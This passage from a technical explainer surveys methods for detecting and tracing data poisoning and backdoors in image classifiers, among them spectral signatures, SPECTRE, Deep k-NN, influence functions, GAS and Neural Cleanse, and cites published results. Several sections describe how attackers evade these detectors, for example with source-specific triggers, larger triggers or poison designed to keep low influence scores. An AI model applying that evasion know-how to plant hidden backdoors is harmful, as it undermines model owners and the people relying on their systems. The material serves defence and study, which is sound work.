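5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, and train a new network on the rest.

Suppose there is only one activation, and that 90 clean examples lie at 0 and 10 poisoned ones at 5. The average is 0.5, so after centring the clean examples lie at −0.5 and the poisoned ones at 4.5. Since v is the only axis, the clean examples score 0.25 and the poisoned ones 20.25.

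The SVD filter among the checks at collection time does almost the opposite, since it scores whatever the main directions fail to capture. A spectral signature is a sign that the poison has created a main direction of its own. To see how, let ε be the share of poison in the class and Δ the difference between the average activations of the two groups. The covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together, is

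Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line between the groups. In the example this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 25 = 2.25, which is the total variance. If the added variance is large compared with the ordinary variation in the class, v will point roughly from the clean examples towards the poison.

Tran and colleagues prove that this works when neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction and

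‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Some cut-off then puts less than a share ε of each group on the wrong side. With 10% poison, the two averages have to be about 7.7σ apart. With 0.25%, as in the city's speed-limit class, they have to be about 49σ apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant. It still shows how quickly the task becomes harder as the poison becomes rarer. Even when the condition holds, up to half of the flags could be false. Clean examples make up 1 − ε of the class, so wrongly flagging a share ε of them produces as many flags as correctly flagging a share 1 − ε of the poison.

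Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, with 5,000 training images of each. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, often a single pixel, as the trigger. In most runs, removing the highest-scoring images left at most a few poisoned ones, although in the worst case 57 of 250 remained. After retraining, the trigger worked barely more often than on a network trained without poison. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to increase the natural variation. Researchers still use it, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.

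The procedure is much more useful for cleaning a dataset than for identifying culprits. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times as many examples as the largest number of poisons they expect. In the example above, they would remove all ten poisons and five clean examples. Precision therefore can't exceed two thirds if the estimate of the amount of poison is right. They also repeat the removal for every label, since a defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose. With ten classes and poison in only one, precision falls to at most 6.7%. Someone investigating an observed failure can avoid this further drop by searching only one class, because the model's wrong answer shows which one to search.

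### SPECTRE

The direction in which a class varies most may be unrelated to the poison. Suppose the speed-limit photographs have a standard deviation of 10 along an axis that separates day from night, and of 1 along an axis for the white square. Poisoned photographs make up 10% of the class and lie 5 units from the clean average on the second axis. The variance is 100 on the first axis and 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 on the second, so the top singular vector captures the difference between day and night. The brightest and darkest photographs get the highest scores, and the poisoned ones get ordinary scores. If one honest supplier took most of the night photographs, they would also receive a large share of the flags.

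*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by whitening the activations, or rescaling them so that clean data would vary equally in every direction. In the example, this means dividing the first axis by 10 and the second by 1. The variances become 1 and 3.25, so the top direction now points to the poison.

Whitening requires the mean and covariance of the clean data, but the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned data. Using the mixture's covariance would hide the signal, because it would shrink the second axis by a factor of √3.25 and leave both axes with a variance of 1. SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimator, which approximates the clean mean and covariance even though some of the data is corrupt. The estimator's mathematical guarantee assumes that clean activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and that there are plenty of examples.

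In practice there are too few examples to estimate the covariance of all the activations accurately. In the experiments, the networks had 4,096 activations and each class had only 5,000 clean examples, so SPECTRE first reduces the activations to a smaller number of directions, k. If k is too small, the reduction may discard the direction that contains the poison, and if it is too large, the covariance estimate becomes unreliable. The algorithm tries different values of k and keeps the one with the highest average outlier score. The score combines the length of the whitened activations with their position along the top directions, since poison may be spread over several directions.

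Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with spectral signatures and a simple form of clustering. One of their CIFAR-10 attacks used a single pixel as the trigger. For that attack, the table shows how often the backdoor worked in a new network they trained after each method had removed the examples it flagged.

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
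| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images in the training data, the two older methods removed mostly clean images, so poisoned images made up a larger share of the remaining data. SPECTRE found 124 of the 125. It found 51 when ordinary whitening replaced the robust version, and none without whitening. SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in a set of clean-label backdoor attacks, some of which used as few as 62.

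However, SPECTRE needs an estimate of the poisoning rate, and it too removes 1.5 times the expected number of poisons, so if it caught all 125 it would also remove about 62 clean images. It did less well in an outside test, *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which hid backdoors in distilled datasets, small synthetic sets that stand in for much larger ones. SPECTRE separated the poison in some cases with pictures of house numbers, but failed on CIFAR-10. On STL10, another set of object pictures, its accuracy never exceeded 50%, even though the experimenters had specified which class to search.

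### Deep k-NN and clean-label poison

Feature collision leaves a different trace. In this clean-label method, an attacker gives photographs of speed-limit signs nearly the same activations as a particular stop sign. The poisoned photographs have the right label, but the examples with the closest activations are stop signs. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proposes finding the k examples with the closest activations to each training example, and discarding the training example if its label is not the most common one among them.

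The number of neighbours, k, should generally be more than twice the number of poisons. Suppose five poisoned speed-limit photographs lie close together among many stop signs. With k = 5, each poison's neighbours are the other four poisons and one stop sign, so the majority label is "speed limit" and the defence keeps all five poisons. Raising k to 11 gives each poison seven stop signs among its neighbours, enough for the defence to remove it. The defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, so Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the size of a class.

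They tested the rule on CIFAR-10 against feature collision, which places poison on top of the target, and a related attack, convex polytope, which surrounds the target with poison. They compared the rule with an L2-norm filter, which is the sphere filter applied to activations.

| Attack | Deep k-NN: poison found | Deep k-NN: clean data discarded | L2-norm: poison found | L2-norm: clean data discarded |
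|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 395 of 800 | 1.0% |
| Convex polytope | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |

Deep k-NN stopped all the attacks, but its precision was low. The 800 feature-collision poisons came from 16 separate attacks with 50 poisons each. In each attack, the defence discarded about 300 clean images, or 0.6% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so its precision was around 14%. In the other test, the dataset had 500 images and each attack used five poisons. The defence discarded roughly 21 clean images along with them, a precision of about 19%.

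The tests also gave the defender a considerable advantage. Peri and colleagues took the activations from networks they had trained on clean data, and poisoned only the data for a later round of training. If the city trains its network from scratch, the poison can influence the activations the filter uses. The filter also needs enough examples of the target's true class. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which introduced a stronger attack of the same family, found that poisoned examples usually passed the filter when they outnumbered the examples of that class. Peri and colleagues had suggested duplicating examples of rare classes before running the filter, and this worked well in their tests.

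Deep k-NN depends on the poison being close to its target, which some clean-label attacks don't require. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) describe one that imitates the target's gradient instead of its activations and succeeds against networks trained from scratch. The activations of their poisoned images were spread among those of the clean ones. They tested an outlier filter on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 poisoned images, or 4% of the training data. All 2,000 were in one class of 5,000 images, so poison made up 40% of that class. The last column below shows how much poison would have been removed by removing the same number of images at random.

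| Images discarded | Poisoned | Clean | Poison expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 248 | 252 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 467 | 533 | 400 |

In the first row, the filter's precision was nearly 50%, less than 10 points above the 40% that picking images at random would have given. The filter left more than 1,700 of the 2,000 poisons in place.

### The same methods against stronger attacks

Shan and colleagues compared several of these methods for traceback with their own, which tests groups of training data by unlearning them. They used spectral signatures to identify poison after a backdoor had caused a failure. The first three attacks below used an image patch as the trigger. The fourth used ordinary glasses that people wore in photographs, and the fifth altered features of malware files so that a classifier would accept them as harmless.

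| Backdoor attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 92.4% |
| Patch, ImageNet | 96.0% | 93.7% |
| Optimised patch, faces | 93.1% | 89.8% |
| Glasses, faces | 43.2% | 67.4% |
| Altered features, malware | 2.1% | 15.1% |

Anyone who relied on the malware result would be wrong about 98 of every 100 files. The attack's designers had also reported that spectral signatures were ineffective against it. The result for glasses is harder to interpret. A pair of glasses looks different from one photograph to the next, which may weaken the signal, but the dataset also had only 762 training images across ten people, which is very little for estimating a direction in a network's activations.

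For clean-label attacks without a trigger, Shan and colleagues tested Deep k-NN and the L2-norm filter. The figures are precision followed by recall.

| Attack | Deep k-NN | L2-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 36.1% / 74.3% | 34.5% / 78.0% |
| Bullseye Polytope, ImageNet | 57.9% / 79.6% | 53.4% / 72.4% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 49.3% / 53.9% | 52.1% / 42.8% |
| Witches' Brew, ImageNet | 53.5% / 47.2% | 51.3% / 44.3% |

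Deep k-NN found nearly all the poison in the tests by Peri and colleagues, but it missed a quarter of the poison in the first row and about half in the last two. A near-perfect result against one clean-label attack is therefore a poor predictor of results against another, even in the same family.

The good results for simple patches are also partly due to the high proportion of poison. On CIFAR-10, 10% of the training data was poisoned, and a precision of 95.3% with a recall of 92.4% implies a false positive rate of about 0.5%. If the same rates held for the city's million photographs, the method would flag 231 of the 250 poisons and around 5,060 clean photographs, for a precision of 4.4%. The real result could easily be worse, since the signal in the activations also weakens as poison becomes rarer. The figures also imply that Shan and colleagues' version flagged about 97 images for every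 100 poisons present. To set a cut-off that well, the city would need to know roughly how much poison was present.

### When poison does not separate

In 2018, Tran and colleagues described spectral signatures as a property of all known backdoor attacks, and Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to evade activation clustering under the same conditions. Attackers have since found several ways to do so.

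A source-specific backdoor has a trigger that works only on inputs from a particular class. An ordinary backdoor might make the network read any sign with a white square as a speed limit, while a source-specific one does this only to stop signs. The network still classifies a warning sign with the same square correctly. To do this, it has to combine the square with the features of a stop sign, so the square dominates the activations much less. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) studied a source-specific attack called TaCT (targeted contamination attack) on a dataset of German traffic signs. The activations of clean and poisoned images became harder to distinguish, which undermines both clustering and spectral signatures. TaCT also defeated SentiNet, a detector that looks for small image regions with an unusually strong influence on the answer.

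Clean-label backdoors can cause the same problem. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on classes with 700 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, and specified which class to examine. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 images the detector flagged was poisoned, so an investigator who trusted the scores would have suspected only innocent contributors. In the best case, the detector found almost half of the poisoned images. A random choice of 135 images would have included about 17 poisoned ones, so finding none suggests that the poisoned images were closer to the middle of the class than many clean ones.

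Even simple triggers sometimes fail to produce a separate group. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, where clustering can't separate the activations well. SPECTRE did remove backdoors of that type, so a better statistical method may still detect the poison.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed that the assumption of latent separability holds for a diverse set of published backdoor attacks, which helps explain why detectors based on it have done so well in experiments. They then designed attacks to reduce the separation, and these detectors performed poorly. Latent separability is thus common when attackers make no effort to avoid it, but a backdoor can be planted without it. If a supplier might have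 known about one of these detectors, a clean result from it is weak evidence that the supplier is honest.

Clean data can also form distinct groups in the activations. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studied triggers that work on unpoisoned networks, and calculated silhouette scores for sets of clean images and sets that also contained images with triggers. The scores overlapped, and many of the highest belonged to purely clean sets. A distinct group may therefore reflect only a distinct kind of photograph. The honest supplier whose camera prints a white date stamp could produce such a group, and because all its photographs would come from one source, the provenance records would seem to confirm the suspicion. Before accusing anyone, the city would have to examine the photographs and check whether they are connected to an observed failure.

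Poison that is hidden in the activations may still be visible elsewhere. When Shan and colleagues tested the TaCT attack, the activations of poisoned and clean training examples overlapped, but comparing the examples' gradients could still separate the two.

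## Matching training examples to a failure by their gradients

A training example helped cause a failure if training on it moved the model's parameters in a direction that made the failure more likely. The city can therefore take a stop sign that its model misclassified, work out which parameter changes would make the wrong answer more likely, and look for the training photographs that produced such changes.

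Let f be the failing photograph together with the wrong label, "speed limit", and let z be a training photograph with its own label. Their gradients are g_f and g_z. The loss on f is low when the model is confident of the wrong answer, so anything that lowers this loss makes the failure more likely. One training step on z moves the parameters by −ηg_z, and if the step is small, the loss on f changes by about

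−η g_f · g_z

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Suppose the model has only two parameters and g_f is (1, 1). A training photograph with gradient (3, −1) has an inner product of 3 − 1 = 2 with g_f, so a training step of size 0.01 on that photograph lowers the failure's loss by about 0.02. A step on a photograph with gradient (−1, −1) would raise the loss by the same amount.

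### Influence functions

The most direct test of a photograph's contribution is to retrain the model without it and see whether the failure remains. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes too much computation. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) estimated the effect of removing an example from the finished model alone, using a technique statisticians had developed for much smaller models.

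Suppose training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimise R(θ), the average loss over all n examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. The best parameters shift by a small amount Δ, to the point that minimises R(θ) + εL(z; θ). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z; θ̂ + Δ) = 0

For small Δ, the first term is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how each entry of R's gradient changes as each parameter changes. Since ∇R(θ̂) is zero, only HΔ remains. The second term is approximately εg_z, and solving HΔ + εg_z = 0 gives

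Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹g_z

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The parameters then move by H⁻¹g_z / n, and the loss on the failure rises by about

I(z, f) = (1/n) g_fᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

This is the influence score. If it is positive, removing z would make the failure less likely.

A model with a single parameter θ shows how good the approximation is. Suppose the training data are 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the loss is ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the average, 1. The gradient for the example 4 is 1 − 4 = −3 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing this example will change θ by −0.75. The true change is −1, since the remaining numbers average 0. With a million examples, the two figures would be almost equal.

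The factor H⁻¹ gives more weight to parameter changes that barely raise the loss on the rest of the training data. Few ordinary photographs contain a white square, for example, so changing how the model responds to one has little effect on that loss.

Koh and Liang used the scores to trace a failure they had caused on purpose. They had records of 20,000 diabetic patients and wanted to predict who would soon return to hospital. The data included 24 young children, and they removed 20 who had not returned, leaving three who had and one who had not. A model trained on the remaining records made wrong predictions for many other children. For one of these errors, the four children in the training data had scores 30 to 40 times as large as any other patient's. The three who had returned pushed the model towards the mistake, and the fourth pushed it away. The scores correctly identified the cause,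 but all four records were genuine, so a high score is not in itself evidence of poisoning.

That model was simple enough for the mathematics to hold. The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that R is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Deep networks satisfy neither condition. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in a small network with 2,616 parameters, but the method has worked less well on larger networks. When Shan and colleagues used influence functions to trace a patch backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network, precision and recall were both below 69%. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, they had no result after 15 days on four GPUs.

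The Hessian accounts for much of the computation because it has one entry for every pair of parameters, or 100 trillion entries for a network with 10 million parameters. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating H⁻¹g_f through repeated multiplications. They do this once per failure, then take the inner product of the result with each training example's gradient.

Influence functions also have a problem that a faster computer would not solve. They estimate the effect of removing one example at a time, but poisoned examples work as a group, so all 250 doctored photographs could get low scores even though together they caused the failure.

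### Adding up the steps of training

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by measuring each example's effect during training. Its method, TracIn, credits an example with the fall in the model's loss on the failure at every step that used the example. If each step uses one example, the credits add up to the total fall in that loss over training. Near-copies then share the credit, whereas a test that removes only one of them misses its effect because the others remain.

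Real training uses batches of many examples, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the one-at-a-time assumption unrealistic. Nor can anyone keep a copy of the model from every step. The practical version of TracIn therefore uses saved checkpoints θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_k and adds up the inner products at each:

TracIn(z, f) = Σᵢ ηᵢ g_z(θᵢ) · g_f(θᵢ)

This method doesn't require a Hessian or training that has reached a minimum. But the choice of checkpoints matters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. Garima and colleagues found that a network learns different classes at different times, and that checkpoints from the end of training add little because the gradients are tiny by then.

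The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training images mislabelled, by ranking every image by its influence on its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. That top fifth is useful to someone correcting labels, but about 60% of the images in it were correctly labelled.

When Garima and colleagues applied TracIn to ImageNet, they left out training images that the model misclassified. These images have large losses and therefore large gradients, so they score strongly for many unrelated inputs. Poisoned examples have small losses and gradients, so they score weakly even for the failures they cause.

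### Why well-learned poison scores low

A successful backdoor is easy for a network to learn. Once the city's network has learned that a white square means "speed limit", it gives the doctored photographs that label with near certainty and has little more to learn from them. With cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's score for an example's training label is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives that label. For a doctored photograph with p = 0.999, the derivative is −0.001. For a snowy speed-limit sign with p = 0.7, it is −0.3, which is 300 times as large. The inner product grows with the size of the gradient, so the ranking strongly favors the snowy photograph.

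Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, call this the low-loss penalty. They correct for it by comparing only the directions of the gradients, dividing the inner product by both lengths. This gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles. Suppose the failure's gradient is again (1, 1), a poisoned photograph's is (0.1, 0.1), and a clean one's is (3, −1).

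| Training photograph | Gradient | Inner product with (1, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Clean | (3, −1) | 2 | 0.45 |

The inner product ranks the clean photograph ten times higher, while the cosine puts the poisoned one first. Using the cosine in TracIn's sum over checkpoints gives gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

GAS(z, f) = Σᵢ ηᵢ (g_z · g_f) / (‖g_z‖ ‖g_f‖)

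with both gradients calculated at checkpoint i.

To check their explanation, Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". These networks classified every new zero as an aeroplane, while networks trained without the zeros were inconsistent and got about half of them wrong. The 150 images were therefore clearly responsible. Yet neither influence functions nor TracIn reliably ranked any of them among the five most influential examples, and influence functions tended to rank frogs there, despite their opposite label. The corrected methods all had zeros in their top five.

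### How much poison GAS finds

Hammoudeh and Lowd then tested GAS on four published attacks. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all cut-offs. A perfect ranking scores 1. For a backdoor in spoken digits, GAS scored between 0.88 and 1.00 depending on the digits, TracIn between 0.30 and 0.90, and influence functions between 0.35 and 0.85.

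An investigator also needs to decide how far down the ranking to go, and the observed failure can settle this:

1. Score every training example against the failure.
2. Subtract the median score and divide by a measure of spread that a few extreme scores can't distort.
3. Remove the examples above a high cut-off and train a new model.
4. If the failure persists, calculate the scores again and repeat, with a lower cut-off if necessary.

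The table shows what this procedure removed. The last column is an approximate precision calculated from the other figures.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, spoken digits | 1% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 92% |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | 73% |
| Targeted, film reviews | 0.07% | 99.6% | 0.02% | 79% |
| Targeted, CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 87% |

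These are good results for such small amounts of poison. The attack in the last row is convex polytope, against which Deep k-NN discarded 4.3% of the clean data. If the rates in that row held for the city's million photographs, the procedure would remove 163 of the 250 poisons and about 200 clean photographs, for a precision of 45%. At the rates in the second row, precision would be only 4%. Even 45% precision isn't enough to accuse anyone over a single photograph, but the city could inspect the roughly 360 removed photographs by hand.

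The procedure stops as soon as the failure disappears, which is sensible for repairing a model but can leave culprits unidentified. In the last row, a third of the poison stayed in the training data, so if several contributors had supplied the poison, some of them might have escaped notice.

GAS also depends on checkpoints from throughout training. In one set of convex polytope attacks, which made the model mistake a deer for a frog, its ranking scored 0.89 with all the checkpoints and 0.60 with only the finished model. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that poison must align with its target at some point in training or the attack would fail, but this alignment may be clearest well before training ends. A city that wants to trace failures should therefore keep checkpoints as well as photographs.

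### Finding the target before a failure

Hammoudeh and Lowd also use the scores to find an attack's target when nobody has reported a failure. Most predictions depend weakly on many training examples and strongly on very few. The target of an attack is unusual because a whole group of poisoned examples influences it strongly.

Their framework for identifying targets, FIT, takes a set of inputs that concern the owner and calculates GAS scores for each, using the label the model gave it. It standardises the scores as in the procedure above and records the κ-th highest, where κ is a small number such as 10. Suppose the tenth-highest score for an ordinary stop sign is 4 units of spread above the median. If the attacker planted 50 photographs to make the model misread one particular stop sign, the tenth-highest score for that sign might be 12. FIT ranks the inputs by this figure, and the city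 can treat the top one like a reported failure.

FIT found the targets of both backdoor attacks and the film-review attack almost perfectly. For convex polytope, which has a single target, the average score was above 0.8. With one target, the score is 1 divided by the target's rank, so the target must have come first in at least 60% of the trials. FIT can only find a target that is in its list of inputs. If none of the city's test photographs shows a white square, FIT can't discover the backdoor. Some input comes first in every ranking, even when there has been no attack, so the city would still have to examine the photographs behind the high scores.

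Hammoudeh and Lowd expect the method to have trouble when there are fewer poisons than κ, when poison makes up around 10% of the data and is no longer unusual, or when an attacker makes the poison look no more influential than clean examples. They tested the third case by redesigning the convex polytope attack to keep its GAS scores low. The quality of the GAS ranking fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and hiding the poison more aggressively reduced the attack's success rate from 63% to 5%. But in three of the four versions of the redesigned attack, the procedure had removed only 18% to 36% of the poison by the time the failure disappeared.

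### Changing the failing input

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, compare each training example's influence before and after a change to the failing input. Suppose the model reads a stop sign with a white square as "speed limit". The investigator blurs or rotates the photograph, gives it a random label such as "no entry", and calculates the influence scores again. The doctored training photographs supported "speed limit" for an image with a white square, so their scores should fall sharply. Li and colleagues call this influence collapse. For training example z and altered failure f′, the change is

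ΔI = I(z, f′) − I(z, f)

A clean photograph's score may also fall after one such change, but it is less likely to fall after all of them. The method therefore makes several changes and flags an example only if its score drops below a threshold after nearly every one. Changing only the label found most of the poison in the two kinds of backdoor tested, but also flagged many clean images. Changing the image as well removed many of these false flags.

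The next table compares Δ-Influence with EK-FAC, the influence-function approximation it builds on. Each method started from one failing input. The figures are precision followed by recall. The frequency trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | EK-FAC | Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 2.8% / 67.1% | 17.6% / 99.1% |
| Frequency trigger, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 2.9% / 100% | 13.3% / 100% |
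| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.8% / 17.4% | 3.3% / 19.4% |
| Patch, CIFAR-100 | 0.7% | 3.2% / 70.0% | 37.3% / 96.9% |
| Frequency trigger, CIFAR-100 | 0.25% | 0.9% / 96.8% | 2.9% / 100% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-100 | 0.25% | 0.4% / 47.2% | 2.1% / 62.4% |

After retraining without the flagged images, all six attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time. With EK-FAC, only three of the six did. Accuracy on ordinary images barely fell. But the flags are poor evidence against contributors, because in the fifth row, finding all 125 poisons meant also flagging about 4,200 clean images.

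Precision improved with more failures. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, Li and colleagues traced a patch backdoor with a poisoning rate of around 10%. Precision rose from 49% with one failing input to 67% with five, and stayed there with ten. For the frequency trigger, it rose only from 26% to 29%. The city should still collect every misread sign it can find before it starts tracing, since extra failures are easy to keep.

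Removing a fifth of the poisoned images was enough to stop the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10. When Li and colleagues instead removed the other four fifths, the attack still worked every time. They conclude that a few of the poisoned images did nearly all the damage. However, the first removal also took out some 2,800 clean images, since only 3.3% of the images it removed were poisoned, while the second took out no clean images. Some of those clean images might have helped the attack, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the poison.

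Earlier evidence supports their conclusion. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, tried different combinations of 500 Witches' Brew poisons and found that about 8% were enough for the attack to succeed. A traceback method that looks for what caused the failure may therefore miss a contributor whose poison did not work, even if that contributor had the same intentions as the others.

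### Filtering by gradient without a failure

Yang and colleagues used their finding to build a filter that needs no observed failure. They argue that the gradient of each effective poison moves along its own path from the gradients of its class towards the target's, so the poison becomes isolated from other examples early in training. Their method, EPIC, repeatedly picks representative examples from each class, assigns every other example to the representative with the most similar gradient, and drops any representative with no others assigned to it. In tests on 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of Witches' Brew from 45% to 1%. It also reduced ordinary accuracy from 95% to 90%, because many clean examples are isolated too.

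EPIC is meant to train a safer model, and the examples it drops are not a list of suspected poisons. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might evade it by making effective poisons with similar gradients. Shan and colleagues' traceback method relies on this kind of similarity. It clusters examples by gradient and then tests the clusters by unlearning.

### Cost and reliability

Influence scores are slow to compute because they require a gradient for every training example, and GAS requires one at every checkpoint. Hammoudeh and Lowd timed the methods on a single older GPU. For the convex polytope attack, with 25,000 training images, scoring one failure took 6.7 hours with GAS, 4.3 hours with influence functions and four minutes with Deep k-NN. At the same rate, GAS would take about 11 days to score one failure against the city's million photographs. A newer GPU would be much faster,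 and scoring many failures together saves time because they share the training gradients. With 135 at once, GAS took 35 minutes per failure.

Garima and colleagues applied TracIn to all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. They used only the network's last layer and three checkpoints, and compressed each gradient to 1,472 numbers. These shortcuts make tracing practical, but they may leave out the layer or the stage of training in which the poison is easiest to see.

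Results also vary a lot between tests. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) poisoned 1% of a training set, using a different 3 × 3 pattern as the trigger for each class. The influence-based methods it compared did poorly at finding the responsible examples, while a new method, InfoLoss, found nearly all of them. Language models can be harder still. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) found that gradient-based methods did poorly when clean and poisoned examples were very similar. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), gradient similarity found between 11% and 22% of the poison, depending on which part of the model's behaviour the experimenters scored.

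An attacker who knows that the city uses influence scores could also try to exploit them. Hammoudeh and Lowd consider an attacker who plants examples so that the removal procedure removes far more data than necessary. They suggest limiting how much the procedure may remove before a person has to investigate.

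## Signs of poisoning in the decision boundary

A backdoor makes one wrong label unusually easy to reach. An inspector can look for this in the finished model, without the training data, by measuring how much an input has to change before the model gives it a particular label. This gives the inspector a suspected target label and sometimes a reconstruction of the trigger, which the city can use to search its training photographs.

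### How a backdoor creates a shortcut

A tiny change to the pixels can make a clean network misread one photograph of a stop sign, as in an evasion attack, but the same change will usually fail on other photographs. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) builds on this difference. In a network trained on clean data, a single change that pushes a whole class across the decision boundary must be much larger than one that pushes a single image across.

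If the network has learned the white square, however, the same nine pixels work on nearly every photograph. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, described this in 2019 as a shortcut into the region of the target label. Let δ_t be the size of the smallest single change that makes the model give label t to inputs of every class. If a trigger T_t has this effect, then

δ_t ≤ |T_t|

because the trigger is itself such a change. Attackers usually keep triggers small to avoid notice, so δ_t should be much smaller for the target label than for the others.

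This bound holds at any poisoning rate. Rare poison is hard to find among the activations of a large class, but if 250 photographs are enough to plant a reliable backdoor, they create the shortcut just as 25,000 would.

### Neural Cleanse

Wang and colleagues search for the smallest trigger by pasting candidates onto clean photographs. A candidate has two parts. The pattern Δ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask m gives a number between 0 and 1 for how far that colour replaces the original:

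x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each label t, the program adjusts m and Δ by gradient descent to make

L(x′, t) + λ|m|

as small as possible over a set of clean photographs. Here L is the loss on the altered photographs when their label is t. The size |m| is the sum of the mask's values, or roughly the number of pixels covered, and λ sets the penalty for covering more. The program varies λ during the search so that the final trigger changes the answer on more than 99% of the photographs.

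Suppose the city's network has ten labels and the searches give triggers of these sizes: 20, 92, 95, 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 105 and 108. The test for an abnormally small one is as follows:

1. Find the median size, which is 99.5.
2. Find how far each size is from the median. The distances run from 0.5 to 79.5, and their own median is 4.
3. Multiply this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. The result is about 5.9.
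4. Divide each label's distance by 5.9. The first label scores 79.5 / 5.9, or about 13.4, and no other label scores above 1.5.
5. Flag any label that scores above 2 and has a trigger smaller than the median.

The test uses medians because one extreme value barely affects them. With the mean and standard deviation, the first label would score less than 3, because its small trigger would inflate the standard deviation.

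Wang and colleagues tested the method on six models with backdoors. All six had a label that scored above 3, while the clean versions all scored below 2. One of the six classified German traffic signs and had a backdoor much like the city's, a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the corner. The search found a trigger in the same place, with a size of 14.7 compared with 16 for the original. The recovered trigger had captured the same backdoor, because briefly retraining the model on correctly labelled images, some carrying the recovered trigger, cut the original trigger's success rate from 97.4% to 0.14%.

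The method also flagged clean labels, including 23 of the 1,283 in a face recognition model. The cutoff should produce roughly that many. If the sizes for clean labels follow a bell curve, each label has about a 2.3% chance of falling far enough below the median to be flagged, which comes to about 29 false flags among 1,283 labels. A clean model with ten labels would have about a 21% chance of at least one false flag.

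An attacker can defeat the test by making the trigger larger. On the traffic signs, squares wider than 14 pixels in a 32-pixel image no longer stood out. An attacker can also plant many backdoors, so that the median no longer represents clean labels. Once more than 8 of the 43 traffic sign labels had a backdoor, the test became unreliable, although the search still recovered each trigger. The test can also fail on a source-specific backdoor, which might affect only stop signs, because the search looks for a change that works on every class.

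### Testing pairs of labels

Xiang and colleagues deal with source-specific backdoors by running a separate search for each ordered pair of classes. For stop signs and "speed limit", they look for a single small pixel change that, when added to clean stop signs, makes the model label at least 80% of them "speed limit". A model with K labels has K(K − 1) such pairs, so ten labels require 90 searches and 43 require 1,806.

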